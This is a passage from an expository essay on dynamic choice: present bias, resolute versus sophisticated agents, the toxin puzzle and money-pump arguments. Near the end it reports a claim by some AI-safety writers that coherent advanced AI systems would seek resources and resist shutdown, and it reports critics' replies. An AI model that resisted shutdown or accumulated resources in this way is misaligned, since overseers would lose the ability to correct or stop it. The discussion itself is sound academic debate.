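Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent's cost is never more than *b* times the lowest possible cost, however large the network, but a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The proof for the sophisticated agent works backwards from the goal. Suppose the lowest-cost route from some point has a first step costing *x* and a remainder costing *y*, and that the bound already holds for later points. If the agent takes that first step, its later steps will cost at most *by*, so the route seems to cost at most *bx* + *by*. The agent chooses the option with the lowest apparent cost, and the real cost is never more than the apparent cost, so the agent's real cost is at most *b*(*x* + *y*).

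Kleinberg and colleagues show that partial foresight gives no such protection if the agent underestimates its bias *b*, because in the worst case it can do as badly as a naive agent. If it overestimates its bias as *b*′, its cost is at most *b*′ times the lowest possible cost. It is therefore safer for the agent to be too pessimistic about its later selves than too optimistic, at least when it is trying to avoid costs.

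These bounds describe the worst case over all tasks, so the naive agent may still do better on a particular task. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that sophistication is always better when costs are immediate and a person does the activity exactly once, but Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a more complicated task where it is worse. In a case of their construction with *b* = 2, the agent can start a job now for 10 and then finish it either immediately for 1 or later for 1.9. It can also do the whole job later for 21.8. A naive agent starts now, because that seems to cost 2 × 10 + 1 = 21. It then puts off finishing, so its total cost is 11.9. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would put off finishing, so starting now seems to cost 2 × 10 + 1.9 = 21.9. It therefore does the whole job later for 21.8, nearly twice the naive agent's total.

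### Immediate rewards

When the agent is collecting rewards rather than avoiding costs, the worst cases are reversed, and a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one. *Sophisticated present bias*, a chapter on behavioural economics, gives an example with films. An agent can watch an acceptable film today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. It halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. A naive agent waits for the great film, which it values at 8 today. But next week it values the good film at 10 and the great one still at 8, so it watches the good one. A sophisticated agent foresees that waiting would lead it to the good film, which is worth only 5 to it today, so it watches the acceptable one.

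The sophisticated agent has not made a mistake by the first self's own ranking, because 6 today is better than a film worth 5 to that self now. It does worse only on what O'Donoghue and Rabin call the long-run perspective, which ignores the extra weight on the present. In general, if only one later self has a choice to make, foresight can't hurt the first self by its own ranking, because the later self does the same thing whether or not the first self has foresight, and a sophisticated first self predicts this correctly. This applies to the agent deciding whether to bind itself to a full check.

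With more selves, foresight can hurt the first self too. Suppose a film worth 1 today gets better by half each week for ten weeks, and the agent can watch it only once. The self in the ninth week would watch it rather than wait, since the final version is worth 1.5 times as much but counts for half. The self before that knows this and would also watch, and so on back to the start, so the sophisticated agent watches the film today. A naive agent keeps waiting for the final version, worth about 58, until the ninth week, when it watches a version worth about 38. The first self values that at about 19, even after halving. The sophisticated first self can't get it by waiting, because its later selves also have foresight and would not wait.

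O'Donoghue and Rabin call this process unwinding and point out that even a tiny bias can cause it. For example, if the agent takes 10 percent off the value of future rewards and the film gets 10 percent better each week for a year, a sophisticated agent watches it at once and gets a reward of 1. A naive agent gets about 129 of a possible 142. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/*b* of the best possible reward, whereas a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share. They also find that binding can make up much of the difference, because in any such task, deleting a small, well-chosen fraction of the steps in advance greatly improves the sophisticated agent's worst case.

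Another of their examples shows that raising a reward can stop a sophisticated agent from starting a job. Starting costs 3, and the agent can then finish immediately for 3 or put off finishing and pay 5. With *b* = 2, it does the job for a reward of 9 or 11, but not for 10. When the reward is 9, the agent knows that if it put off the last step, it would never finish, because that step would feel like 10. It would therefore finish immediately, so the job seems to cost 9 and the agent starts. When the reward is 10, it would be willing to finish late, so it would put off finishing. The job then seems to cost 11, and the agent doesn't start.

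### When every self would prefer another plan

A sophisticated agent can end up with a dominated outcome even when nobody offers it a way to bind itself. In *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, Zhang (2023) constructs a problem with exactly one consistent plan and shows that every self before the final moment would be better off under another plan. At each moment between time 0 and time 1, the agent chooses a number from −1 to 1. The cost at that moment is the product of this number, the total of all later choices, and a factor that alternates between 1 and 6. Each self wants to minimize the total cost from its own moment onwards.

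The current self does best by choosing −1 if the later choices add up to more than zero, and 1 if they add up to less than zero. Zhang proves that the only consistent plan is to choose zero throughout, which gives every self a total cost of zero. The better plan alternates between long stretches, where the factor is 1 and the agent chooses 1, and stretches a third as long, where the factor is 6 and the agent chooses −1. Later choices then always add up to more than zero, so the agent loses a little in the long stretches and gains more in the short ones. The self at time 0 has a total cost of −1/32, and every later self before the end also has a total cost below zero. But this plan is not consistent, because each self in a long stretch would rather choose −1.

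Zhang notes that when the number of decisions is finite, every self except the last can gain in this way. Naive plans can be dominated too. He compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People in that position may not trust each other, but Zhang argues that an agent has no reason not to cooperate with its own future selves.

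Trust alone would not solve the problem, because a self in a long stretch would gain by departing from the better plan even if it were certain that all the others would follow it. To carry out the plan, such selves would have to act against their current preferences, as a resolute agent does, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational or even possible.

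## Kavka's toxin: whether to keep a plan one no longer prefers

Hammond's resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops, although by then they would rather continue. It is hard to judge whether this is rational, because the drug has changed what the person wants. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the person's values stay the same.

An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. He will pay them a million dollars by 10 a.m. tomorrow if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention. They don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and they are free to change their mind after receiving it.

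Someone who plans to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow doesn't intend to drink the toxin. At most, as Kavka puts it, they intend to intend. The contract also forbids them from hiring a hitman to kill them if they fail to drink, signing away everything they own to a political party they dislike unless they drink, or having a hypnotist implant the intention. They therefore seem unable to earn the million dollars, even though they would gladly be ill for a day to get it.

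Kavka argues that people can't form intentions at will, because an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for the act itself. This person has good reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, so they can't form the intention, just as they couldn't make themselves believe something because they would be paid to believe it.

Suppose the million is worth 100 units and the illness lowers the value of an outcome by 10. Getting the money without drinking is then worth 100, getting it and drinking is worth 90, and getting nothing is worth 0. The person ranks these outcomes the same way tonight and tomorrow, preferring both times to get the money without drinking, so they are not dynamically inconsistent in the sense used here. Nothing unforeseen happens, and the contract forbids binding. The puzzle therefore isolates the question that resolute choice raises, because if the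 person has any reason to drink tomorrow, it can only come from having planned to.

A sophisticated agent predicts that it won't drink, so it can't intend to, and it gets 0. A resolute agent intends to drink, does so, and gets 90. A naive agent that wrongly expected to drink could collect the money and then skip the toxin, but the billionaire's terms exclude ignorance, as Hinchman (2017) notes in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*

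### The argument for drinking

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that it is rational to drink the toxin. He starts with a case adapted from Hume, in which one farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's and both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by returning the help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. Both would be better off if the first farmer could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the help, but he can't, because he knows he will have no reason to do it.

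Gauthier concludes that the farmer deliberates in the wrong way. In his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it leads to and the actions it makes possible. An action is rational if such a way of deliberating supports it. If they always do whatever is best from now on, the farmer loses his neighbour's help and the person with the vial misses out on a million dollars. An agent does better if it considers only actions compatible with its earlier commitments, so one that sincerely intended to drink the toxin should drink it.

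Critics can agree that it is worth becoming the kind of person who would drink the toxin, and still call drinking it irrational. Gauthier replies by imagining that the person could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in their mouth that releases the toxin in the morning, and that the billionaire would accept this as proof of intention. That would be worth doing for a million dollars. Deciding to drink gets the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier concludes that it must be rational too.

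The comparison supports deciding to drink the toxin but not actually drinking it. The person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning, whereas someone who has only decided to drink must still choose whether to do so, with the money already in the bank. Gauthier answers that if the decision is rational but drinking is not, rational people have to outwit their own rationality. He sees no reason to accept a theory with this result when another is available.

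McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) also defends resolute choice by its practical benefits. According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen requires a plan that the agent can defend both when planning and when choosing. He argues that binding oneself in advance uses up resources that both the planning self and the choosing self value, so both gain if the agent can coordinate without it.

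The agent that checks work is in this position if it can bind itself by giving up 1 unit of value, since both its selves prefer the full check, X, to X minus 1. The deadline self has therefore benefited from the agent's ability to keep its plans. But as with the toxin, it already has that benefit when it must act, and it could gain another 2.4 by switching to the quick check, Y.

McClennen's argument does not apply if binding is impossible or lowers the outcome's value by 3. A sophisticated agent would then do the quick check, which the deadline self prefers. If the deadline self kept to the plan instead, it would serve the planning self at its own expense.

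### Plans that turn out badly

Even when the selves share their values, carrying out a sensible plan can be disastrous. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One makes bomb threats to try to enslave the other. The other's best protection is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Ignoring this threat means death. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that ignoring it would still be rational, but later revised his view.

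In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier holds that an agent should keep a commitment only if it expects to do better by keeping it than if it had never made one. The person who drinks the toxin meets this condition, since they get 90 instead of 0. The person on the island does not, because even slavery would have been better than death.

The condition makes some useful commitments impossible. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has a four in five chance of being worth 8 to a farmer and a one in five chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so an assurance looks worth giving. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing, returning the help will leave the farmer worse off than if he had given no assurance, so he won't return it. His neighbour would help only in return for an unconditional assurance, and so doesn't help.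 Gauthier partly solves this by letting agents commit to general policies, whose gains on other occasions can make up for a loss on this one. But no policy can justify carrying out a threat if the loss would exceed all those gains.

The same condition covers the full check if the agent could have bound itself for 1, because the deadline self prefers X to X minus 1 even by its own weights. The condition fails if the agent had no way to bind itself, because without a commitment the deadline self would have had Y.

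### Looking back from the end of the plan

Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, defends a more limited kind of resolve. He points out that people have too little time and attention to make every decision from scratch, and can organise their lives only if they can predict what they will do. They therefore have reason to keep their plans fairly stable. But he adds a no-regret condition, which says that the agent should expect, at the end of the plan, to be glad if it has kept the plan and to regret having abandoned it if it hasn't.

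This condition distinguishes the toxin from ordinary temptation. Suppose someone decides in the morning to have only one drink at a party. They know they will want more in the evening, and that they would regret having more the next day. They won't regret having stopped at one, so they should keep the plan. Someone who drinks the toxin, by contrast, will regret making themselves ill for money they already had. They should therefore not drink it, and because they know this in advance, they can't intend to drink it.

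Lecture notes on the problem (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009) contrast this view with two others that seem unsatisfactory. Sophisticated agents give in to temptation, while strongly resolute agents resemble a machine locked into its plan.

For the agent that checks work, the condition makes the answer depend on the agent's weights when it looks back after the deadline. If they have returned to what they were when it made the plan, it will regret a quick check, so at the deadline it should do the full one. If the pressure continues and the weights stay as they were at the deadline, it will regret the full check instead. What the agent would have to give up to bind itself to the plan makes no difference here.

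But the person at the party currently thinks that another drink is the better choice, and it isn't obvious why tomorrow's regret should count for more. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, accepts that acting against one's present evaluation is normally a failure of self-governance. He also rejects McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between selves, because the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks it. He proposes that planning agents can also aim to govern their own lives over time. Dropping a plan breaks the connection between what an agent intended and what they do, so this aim gives them a reason to keep the plan and can tip their present evaluation back towards it. Other aims can still outweigh that reason. The aim doesn't favour drinking the toxin, because governing one's life over time includes acting in ways that fit how one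 will later look back on them.

Suppose the deadline self values keeping its plans at 3 units. The full check is then worth 7.4 to it and the quick check 6.8, so it does the full check. If it values keeping its plans at only 2 units, the full check is worth 6.4, so it does the quick one. Tenenbaum (2021), in *On self-governance over time*, accepts that self-governance can support norms of coherence at a single time, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can play the role Bratman gives it.

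### Keeping a plan or changing one's mind

An agent that does the full check because it values keeping its plans is acting on its preferences, since that value makes it prefer the full check. Kavka allowed for such agents when he remarked that it could help to be one of those "strange people" who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. With the numbers used here, the pride would have to be worth more than 10 to outweigh the illness. Such a person doesn't need a third way of choosing, because they can be a sophisticated chooser with one more value.

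Defenders of resolute choice therefore face a dilemma. If the later self prefers to keep the plan, it is only doing what it prefers. If it doesn't, critics can ask what reason it has to drink the toxin, since drinking only makes it ill. Gauthier takes the second option and denies that an agent's reasons all come from what would be best from now on. He thinks the reason to drink can come from the reason to have formed the intention. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it.

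The two kinds of agent would behave differently if the illness were worse. Suppose it reduced the payoff by 50 instead of 10. An agent that valued keeping its plans at 20 would know it wasn't going to drink, so it couldn't form the intention and would get nothing. Gauthier's agent would drink and end up with 50, because that is still better than having made no commitment.

### The Russian nobleman

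In the toxin puzzle, the earlier and later selves both value the million, so the self that has to drink has at least benefited from the plan. When values change, the plan may bring no benefit that both selves value. Gauthier leaves these cases aside, noting only that a change in values can sometimes make it reasonable to change one's mind.

*Persons and Promises* (Futility Closet, 2016) quotes Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of her husband as "his corrupted later self".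 She promises. When his ideals do fade and he asks her to revoke the document, she refuses, because she made the promise to the young man and doesn't believe that the man now asking can release her from it.

The young man uses a binding document because he doesn't trust his older self to keep the plan. The arguments for resolute choice would give the older man little reason to keep it voluntarily, because being trustworthy would have saved him at most the cost of the document, while keeping the plan means giving up his estates.

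The no-regret condition doesn't protect the young man's plan either. If his ideals have faded for good, he will spend the rest of his life regretting that he gave away the land. Hinchman argues that expected regret is the wrong test in such cases. He imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make them hate their parents. This person decides to spend a week showing their parents love before joining, although they expect to regret it ever after. They can obviously form this intention, and the coming regret is no reason against it. Hinchman concludes that the test is whether the agent would regret trusting its earlier intention if the outlook behind that intention continued, not whether it will in fact have regrets.

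If agents always applied this test, however, they could ignore every future change in their values. Hinchman thinks this would sometimes be irrational, because some changes are a normal part of life. People expect to grow more conservative with age, for example, or to see the suburbs differently once they have children. The nobleman's loss of his ideals could be a corruption, as he fears, or an ordinary effect of getting older.

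Treating the older man as a different self gives reasons both for and against keeping the young man's plan. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, holds that personal identity consists in psychological and physical continuities, which are matters of degree, and that past commitments bind less when the connection is weak. That supports the wife's refusal, since she made her promise to someone other than the older man. But it also means the older man has little obligation to carry out the plan, and that the young man is giving away what will, in effect, be another person's land.

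### Each self alone, or all of them together

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden accepts this separation between selves for all questions of rationality, not just for people whose values have changed. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. Hedden argues that, for rationality, the relationship between two time-slices of the same person is not importantly different from that between time-slices of two people. His reasons include puzzle cases in which it is unclear whether two time-slices belong to the same person, and the view that rationality depends on the agent's own perspective. In *Reasons without Persons*, he adds that how people are at other times plays no special role in what rationality requires of them now.

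On this view, the planning self should want the full check, and it may spend up to 2.4 on binding the deadline self, as it might to restrain another person. The deadline self should then do the quick check if it can. The earlier plan may give it useful information, as another person's advice would, but has no authority over it. Nobody should drink the toxin. These are the recommendations of sophisticated choice, and neither self is at fault. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains that finding fault here would require a norm that an agent can break over time without breaking any norm that applies at a single moment. Hedden holds that there are no such norms.

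In a variation on the nobleman's story, he gives generously to liberal causes when young and to conservative ones when old. The gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept his money, and it can seem that something has gone wrong. Hedden replies that requirements of rationality apply to single actions, not to sequences of them. Stable intentions are desirable, but people who lack them are not irrational. Podgorski (2016) argues the opposite, that all norms of rationality apply to processes that take time.

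In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew also divides a person into selves with different values, but he wants each decision to take account of all of them. He came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes treating himself as a collective and choosing by a weighted average of the values of his past, present and future selves.

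The result for the two checks depends on how weight is divided between the planning self's values and the deadline self's values. These values can be averaged because a unit of money is worth the same to both selves. Without some common scale, there would be no obvious way to combine them.

| Weight on the planning self's values | Full check, X | Quick check, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.32 | 5.84 |
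| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 5.68 | 6.16 |
| 0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

The full check scores higher whenever the planning self's values get more than half the weight, so the result can depend on which selves the agent counts. Suppose the agent also counts the self that looks back after the deadline, whose weights have returned to those of the planning self. If all three selves count equally, the planning self's values get two-thirds of the weight, and the full check scores about 6.5 and the quick check about 5.7.

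Averaging removes the disagreement only if both selves use the same average. Suppose each self gives its own values a weight of 0.6 and the other self's 0.4. The planning self still prefers the full check and the deadline self still prefers the quick one, but each by only 0.48 instead of 2.4. Averaging also doesn't solve the toxin puzzle, because both selves in that puzzle already have the same values and would rather not drink.

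For the nobleman, averaging might mean giving away part of the land. But he would have to give some weight to values he now considers corrupt, and his older self would have to give some weight to ideals that no longer move him. An agent that cares only about its current values may see no reason to do either, unless it already thinks of itself as a collective.

### What counts as the agent

Some of these disagreements come from different views of what an agent is. Hedden judges the rationality of each time-slice, the person at a single moment, while Pettigrew judges the rationality of the collective made up of a person's selves. Bratman insists that there is only one agent, who acts at different times, and he speaks of its selves acting "together" only metaphorically. Mitrouchev and Buonomo argue that economists who ask which of a person's selves has authority over the others should draw on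 accounts of what makes someone the same person over time.

Other parts of the dispute do not depend on such premises. However we count agents, both selves prefer a full check without the cost of binding to a full check with it, and an agent that can intend to drink the toxin ends up richer than one that can't. Whether people can form an intention they have no reason to carry out is a question about intentions. Hinchman also argues that planning does not require a settled identity and that what matters is how an agent holds itself accountable for following its own intention.

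An account of identity would not settle what the nobleman should do either. Even if everyone agreed that he was one person from youth to old age, he would have held both sets of values, and he would still need a reason to act on one set rather than the other when deciding what happens to the land.

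## A trader's offers: when changing weights cost an agent money

When an agent's selves disagree, a trader may be able to run a money pump, in which each trade suits the self that makes it but the agent loses money overall. Suppose a trader runs the checking service and the agent holds a booking for one of the two checks. Until the work begins, the agent can swap it for a booking for the other check if the trader agrees. As before, the planning self values the full check, X, at 7.6 and the quick check, Y, at 5.2. The deadline self values X at 4.4 and Y at 6.8.

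### A round trip for the naive agent

The agent starts with a booking for the quick check. While it is planning, the trader offers to change this to a full check for 1. The agent accepts because it values the full check at 6.6 after paying 1, compared with 5.2 for the quick check. Under the deadline, the trader offers to change the booking back for another 1. The agent now values the full check at 3.4 after paying 1 and the quick check at 4.8 after paying 2, so it accepts again. It now has the booking it started with and is 2 poorer.

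The agent will accept either swap for any fee below 2.4, so the trader can collect almost 4.8 per round trip. With a new job every week and a fee of 1 per swap, the agent would lose 104 a year.

The agent did not get value for its money, even though each self paid 1 for something worth 2.4 to it. The deadline self reversed the planning self's purchase before the check took place, and paid for a booking that it would have had for free if the planning self had bought nothing.

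The naive agent would still lose the 2 if it were told about both offers in advance. It would see that it could end up with Y, X minus 1 or Y minus 2, decide that X minus 1 was best, and buy the full check expecting to keep it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, distinguishes this from myopic choice, in which an agent treats each offer as if it were the only choice it would make. A myopic agent would also lose the 2, but without abandoning a plan.

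The trader can profit even if both selves prefer the full check, as long as the amount the agent will pay for it changes predictably. Suppose the deadline lowers the weight on thoroughness from 0.7 to 0.55. The planning self will pay up to 2.4 to have X instead of Y, but the later self values the difference at 0.6. The trader can therefore sell the agent a full check for 2.3 and later pay it 0.7 to go back to the quick one. Each self gains by its own weights, but the agent ends up with Y and 1.6 less money.

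A sophisticated agent foresees that if it accepted the first offer, it would swap back and end up with Y minus 2. Its planning self values that at 3.2 and keeping Y at 5.2, so it refuses, and the trader gets nothing. A resolute agent buys the full check for 1 and keeps it.

### A protection payment from the sophisticated agent

If the agent foresees its later choices and starts with a booking for the full check (X), the trader can make money in a different way. The trader announces that, under the deadline, it will offer to change the booking to a quick check (Y) for 1. The agent knows it will accept, because its deadline self values Y minus 1 at 5.8 and X at 4.4. But its planning self values Y minus 1 at only 4.2 and X minus 3 at 4.6, so it accepts when the trader offers to drop the plan for 3.

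The agent has now paid 3 for a booking it already had. Both selves prefer X to X minus 3, and the agent would have kept X if it had refused both offers.

The trader can charge more for protection by raising the price of the later swap. If that price is *q*, the planning self will pay up to 2.4 + *q* to prevent the swap, and the deadline self will accept the swap as long as *q* is below 2.4. The protection fee can therefore approach 4.8, the same limit as for the round trip. If the pressure comes and goes twice before the check is due, there are four selves instead of two. Each will pay up to 2.4 to get its way, plus whatever the next self would otherwise pay, so the limit for the first payment doubles to 9.6.

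The naive agent avoids this pump by mistake. It expects to refuse the later swap, so it doesn't buy protection, and then it pays 1 for the quick check. The deadline self prefers this outcome to X, so the outcome is not dominated. A resolute agent refuses both offers and keeps the full check.

| Chooser | Starts with Y and is offered the round trip | Starts with X and is offered protection |
|---|---|---|
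| Naive | Y minus 2 | Y minus 1 |
| Sophisticated | Y | X minus 3 |
| Resolute | X minus 1 | X |

Only the naive agent's Y minus 2 and the sophisticated agent's X minus 3 are dominated outcomes.

### What the trader needs

The trader has to know when the agent's weights will change, or be able to change them, for example by setting the deadline. If the deadline has only a one in four chance of arriving, the planning self expects to lose 0.85 by going without protection, so the trader could charge it a fee of 0.8 but not 3. It would pay 3 only if the chance were above about 88 percent.

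The agent must also know as much as the trader. Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight* that anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent, so such a loss isn't a sign of irrationality. The naive agent may know every offer in advance, but it wrongly predicts how it will respond, so its loss could be due to that bad forecast rather than to its changing weights. A bad forecast can't explain the protection payment, because the sophisticated agent forecasts everything correctly.

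Paying the trader 3 for a promise not to sell the quick check is worthwhile only if the agent can enforce the promise. Otherwise, the trader would gain by taking the 3 and selling the quick check anyway. An agent that expected this would foresee ending up with Y minus 4 and refuse to pay. The promise is also useless if another trader can sell the deadline self a quick check.

Finally, the agent must not have a rule that refers to its past choices. If it never paid to get back something it had given up, it would keep the full check after the first swap, and the round trip would fail. This rule doesn't prevent the protection payment, because the agent has not given anything up. A rule against paying for what it already has would stop it from buying protection, but the deadline self would then buy the quick check, leaving the planning self with an outcome it values at 4.2 instead of 4.6.

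People can take advantage of an agent even when some of these conditions do not hold. Companies profit from customers who misjudge their own later behaviour, and customers have won concessions from an AI shopkeeper. Neither case involves a complete cycle of trades.

### Cyclic preferences and foresight

Philosophers have mostly used money pumps to argue against cyclic preferences, which form a circle at a single time. In Gustafsson's example, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they also prefer the assistant professorship to the full one, because the $1,000 difference in pay is large enough to matter. They start with the full professorship, and a dean charges them $20 for each swap to a contract they like better. After three swaps they have their original contract and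 have lost $60.

The agent with the deadline never has cyclic preferences at any one moment, because each of its selves ranks options by a weighted sum, and a ranking by numerical score can't be cyclic. An agent with several values can have cyclic preferences if it compares options in some other way, even if its values never change. Rabinowicz describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Someone who can't tell similar shades apart might notice a difference in only one colour when comparing any two boxes. If they choose by that colour, they may prefer the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

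Foresight protects the professor from the dean's original scheme. They know they would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave them back in the full professorship and $60 poorer. They would rather keep the assistant professorship they got from the first swap, so they stop there. Rabinowicz once thought that foresight always protects people with cyclic preferences, but he later devised a money pump that works even on people who have foresight.

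In his version, the dean makes three offers whatever happens, and repeats any offer the professor refuses. The professor will accept the last offer, since no more will follow. At the second offer, they therefore expect to make one more swap whether or not they accept now. If they accept, they will end up one step further round the circle, with a contract they like better than the one they would end up with by refusing. The same is true at the first offer, so they accept all three and lose $60.

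This reasoning assumes that the professor would still expect to choose rationally later, even after making a choice that the same reasoning counts as irrational. Gustafsson finds this implausible and presents a money pump that avoids the assumption by putting the payment first. The professor can pay to keep the full professorship and end the bargaining. If they refuse, the dean will offer the associate professorship, and if they refuse that too, the assistant one. They would accept the assistant professorship at the last step, so at the second step they would accept the associate one, which they prefer to the assistant one. They prefer the full professorship to the associate one, even after paying a little, so they pay at the start.

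*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) also uses a problem in which each move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. *A Deluxe Money Pump* instead answers the appeal to foresight with dominance reasoning.

As in Gustafsson's pump, an agent who makes the protection payment pays at the start to prevent a later trade and then has no more choices to make. But the professor in Gustafsson's pump is protecting themselves from preferences they already have, while the planning self is protecting itself from a deadline self with different weights. Gustafsson also extends his pump so that someone with cyclic preferences may pay over $1,000,000 for what they already had, whereas the limit on the protection payment depends on how often the weights change.

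### From loss to irrationality

Gustafsson's main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. One objection is that the professor couldn't have kept the contract for free, because they can't make themselves refuse the later offers. Gustafsson replies that the first payment is sensible given the professor's preferences, but that it is irrational to have preferences that make such a payment sensible.

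That reply is less convincing when weights change. The professor's cyclic preferences cause the whole problem by themselves. But the planning self's preferences would not lead to a loss if the deadline self shared them, and the reverse is also true. Calling the agent irrational therefore requires the further premise that a rational agent's weights must stay in agreement over time, which is the very point in dispute.

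The philosopher David Christensen raised a similar objection about beliefs in 1991. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in five chance that they will be brainwashed into doubting a claim. If that happens, they will think the claim is 50 percent likely, but they now think it would still be 75 percent likely in that case. In Rabinowicz's version of the example, a bookmaker sells them two bets, both fair by their present beliefs. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if the brainwashing happens. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a refund if the brainwashing does not happen.

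If there is no brainwashing, the agent loses 1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If there is, they win 4 on the first bet but lose 5 on the second, because they sell it back for 10, which now seems fair to them. Either way, they lose 1 overall. Yet it's reasonable to distrust beliefs that result from brainwashing. Foreseeing the loss doesn't help them avoid it if the bookmaker adds a tiny bonus to each bet and will make the later offer whether or not they take the earlier bets, because refusing those bets would only mean missing the bonus.

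Christensen compared such a person to two people who share their money but disagree. In Rabinowicz's version for preferences, a wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, while her husband prefers *z* to *y*. A trader lets her swap *x* for *y*, lets him swap *y* for *z*, and then lets her swap *z* for *x*, charging a fee each time. The couple end up with *x* again and less money, but neither has been irrational.

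Suppose one colleague plans the job with a weight of 0.7 on thoroughness, another delivers it with a weight of 0.3, and both spend from one budget. The trader can lead them through the same round trip, or sell the planner protection from the deliverer's later choice. The colleagues have good reason to make an agreement with each other, but if they didn't, that wouldn't show that either had irrational preferences.

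One could object that we expect more unity from a single agent than from two colleagues. Rabinowicz grants that the comparison with colleagues is imperfect for cyclic preferences, because the professor doesn't expect their preferences to change. It suits the agent with the deadline better, since that agent does expect a change. Rabinowicz concludes that control over one's later choices is a valuable ability that people have in varying degrees, but that rationality doesn't require it. The agent still has a practical reason to coordinate its selves if it can, which is to avoid the sure loss.

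### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. According to *Money pumping*, an agent is vulnerable to them only to the extent that its preferences violate the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Completeness requires that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Continuity rules out options so good or bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs any difference between other options.

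Some writers predict that advanced AI systems will avoid needless losses and will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility. They infer that such systems would seek resources and resist being shut down. They often use the term "coherence theorems" for the results behind the prediction.

Critics reply that no theorem shows that an agent will lose money just because its preferences break the axioms of expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Their theorem doesn't cover trades or losses. Money-pump arguments connect breaking an axiom to losing money, but they need extra assumptions about how the agent chooses.

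The critics focus on completeness. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* borrows an example from Ruth Chang in which someone can't say that a cup of coffee tastes better than a cup of tea, worse, or exactly as good. If they were indifferent, they would prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the coffee, but they don't. This person might swap the tea for the coffee, and then the coffee for a slightly worse tea, though their preferences don't require either swap. They can protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If their preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming, this rule prevents every money pump of this kind and never makes them act against a preference.

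Gustafsson rejects rules like this because he assumes that what is rational at any point depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* compares considering past options to the sunk cost fallacy, but it concludes that people can sometimes money-pump themselves without being any less rational, rather than that preferences must be complete.

Even if these replies are right about rationality, they don't establish what AI systems will do. A developer could build in the rule, or a system could learn it in training, whether or not philosophers approve of it. Gustafsson also assumes that the likelihood of a money pump makes no difference to whether an agent is rational, because being rational should not depend on luck. That likelihood does matter for predicting whether AI systems will change to avoid money pumps, since the prediction depends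 on how often they will meet them.

Changing weights are a separate problem from incomplete preferences. If the agent with the deadline always ranks gambles by their average value under its current weights, it satisfies all four axioms at every moment, but the trader can still take its money. So satisfying the axioms protects an agent only if its preferences are also consistent over time.

The memory rule also works less well for this agent. After the first swap of the round trip, the agent has turned down the quick check, Y. The deadline self ranks both remaining options, X minus 1 and Y minus 2, below Y, so the rule forbids both. A weaker rule would forbid only options that every self ranks below something the agent has turned down. This weaker rule works, but only by making the agent somewhat resolute, because the agent must keep X minus 1 even though the deadline self values it at 1.4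 less than Y minus 2.

An AI system with changing weights could therefore avoid these losses if it had such a rule, kept to its plans, or bound itself in advance. Money pumps give a reason to expect some protection against exploitation, but not any particular kind.

### When competition protects the agent

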